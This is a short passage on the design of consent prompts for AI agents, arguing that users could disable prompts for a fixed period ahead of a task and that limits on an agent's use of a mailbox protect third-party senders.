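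Products could also respect people's choices without relying on the ones they make in a hurry. A user who wants no prompts could turn them off in the settings for a fixed period before starting work, instead of clicking "don't ask again" halfway through a task. If keeping the prompts takes no more effort, someone who calmly makes the same choice each time the period ends is probably expressing a real preference rather than present bias.

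A user's freedom to take risks doesn't extend to other people's data. The traveller's mailbox contains messages from friends, colleagues and the conference organisers, none of whom agreed to let an agent read what they wrote. Limiting what the agent may do with those messages protects the senders from the traveller's decision, so the objection to paternalism doesn't apply.
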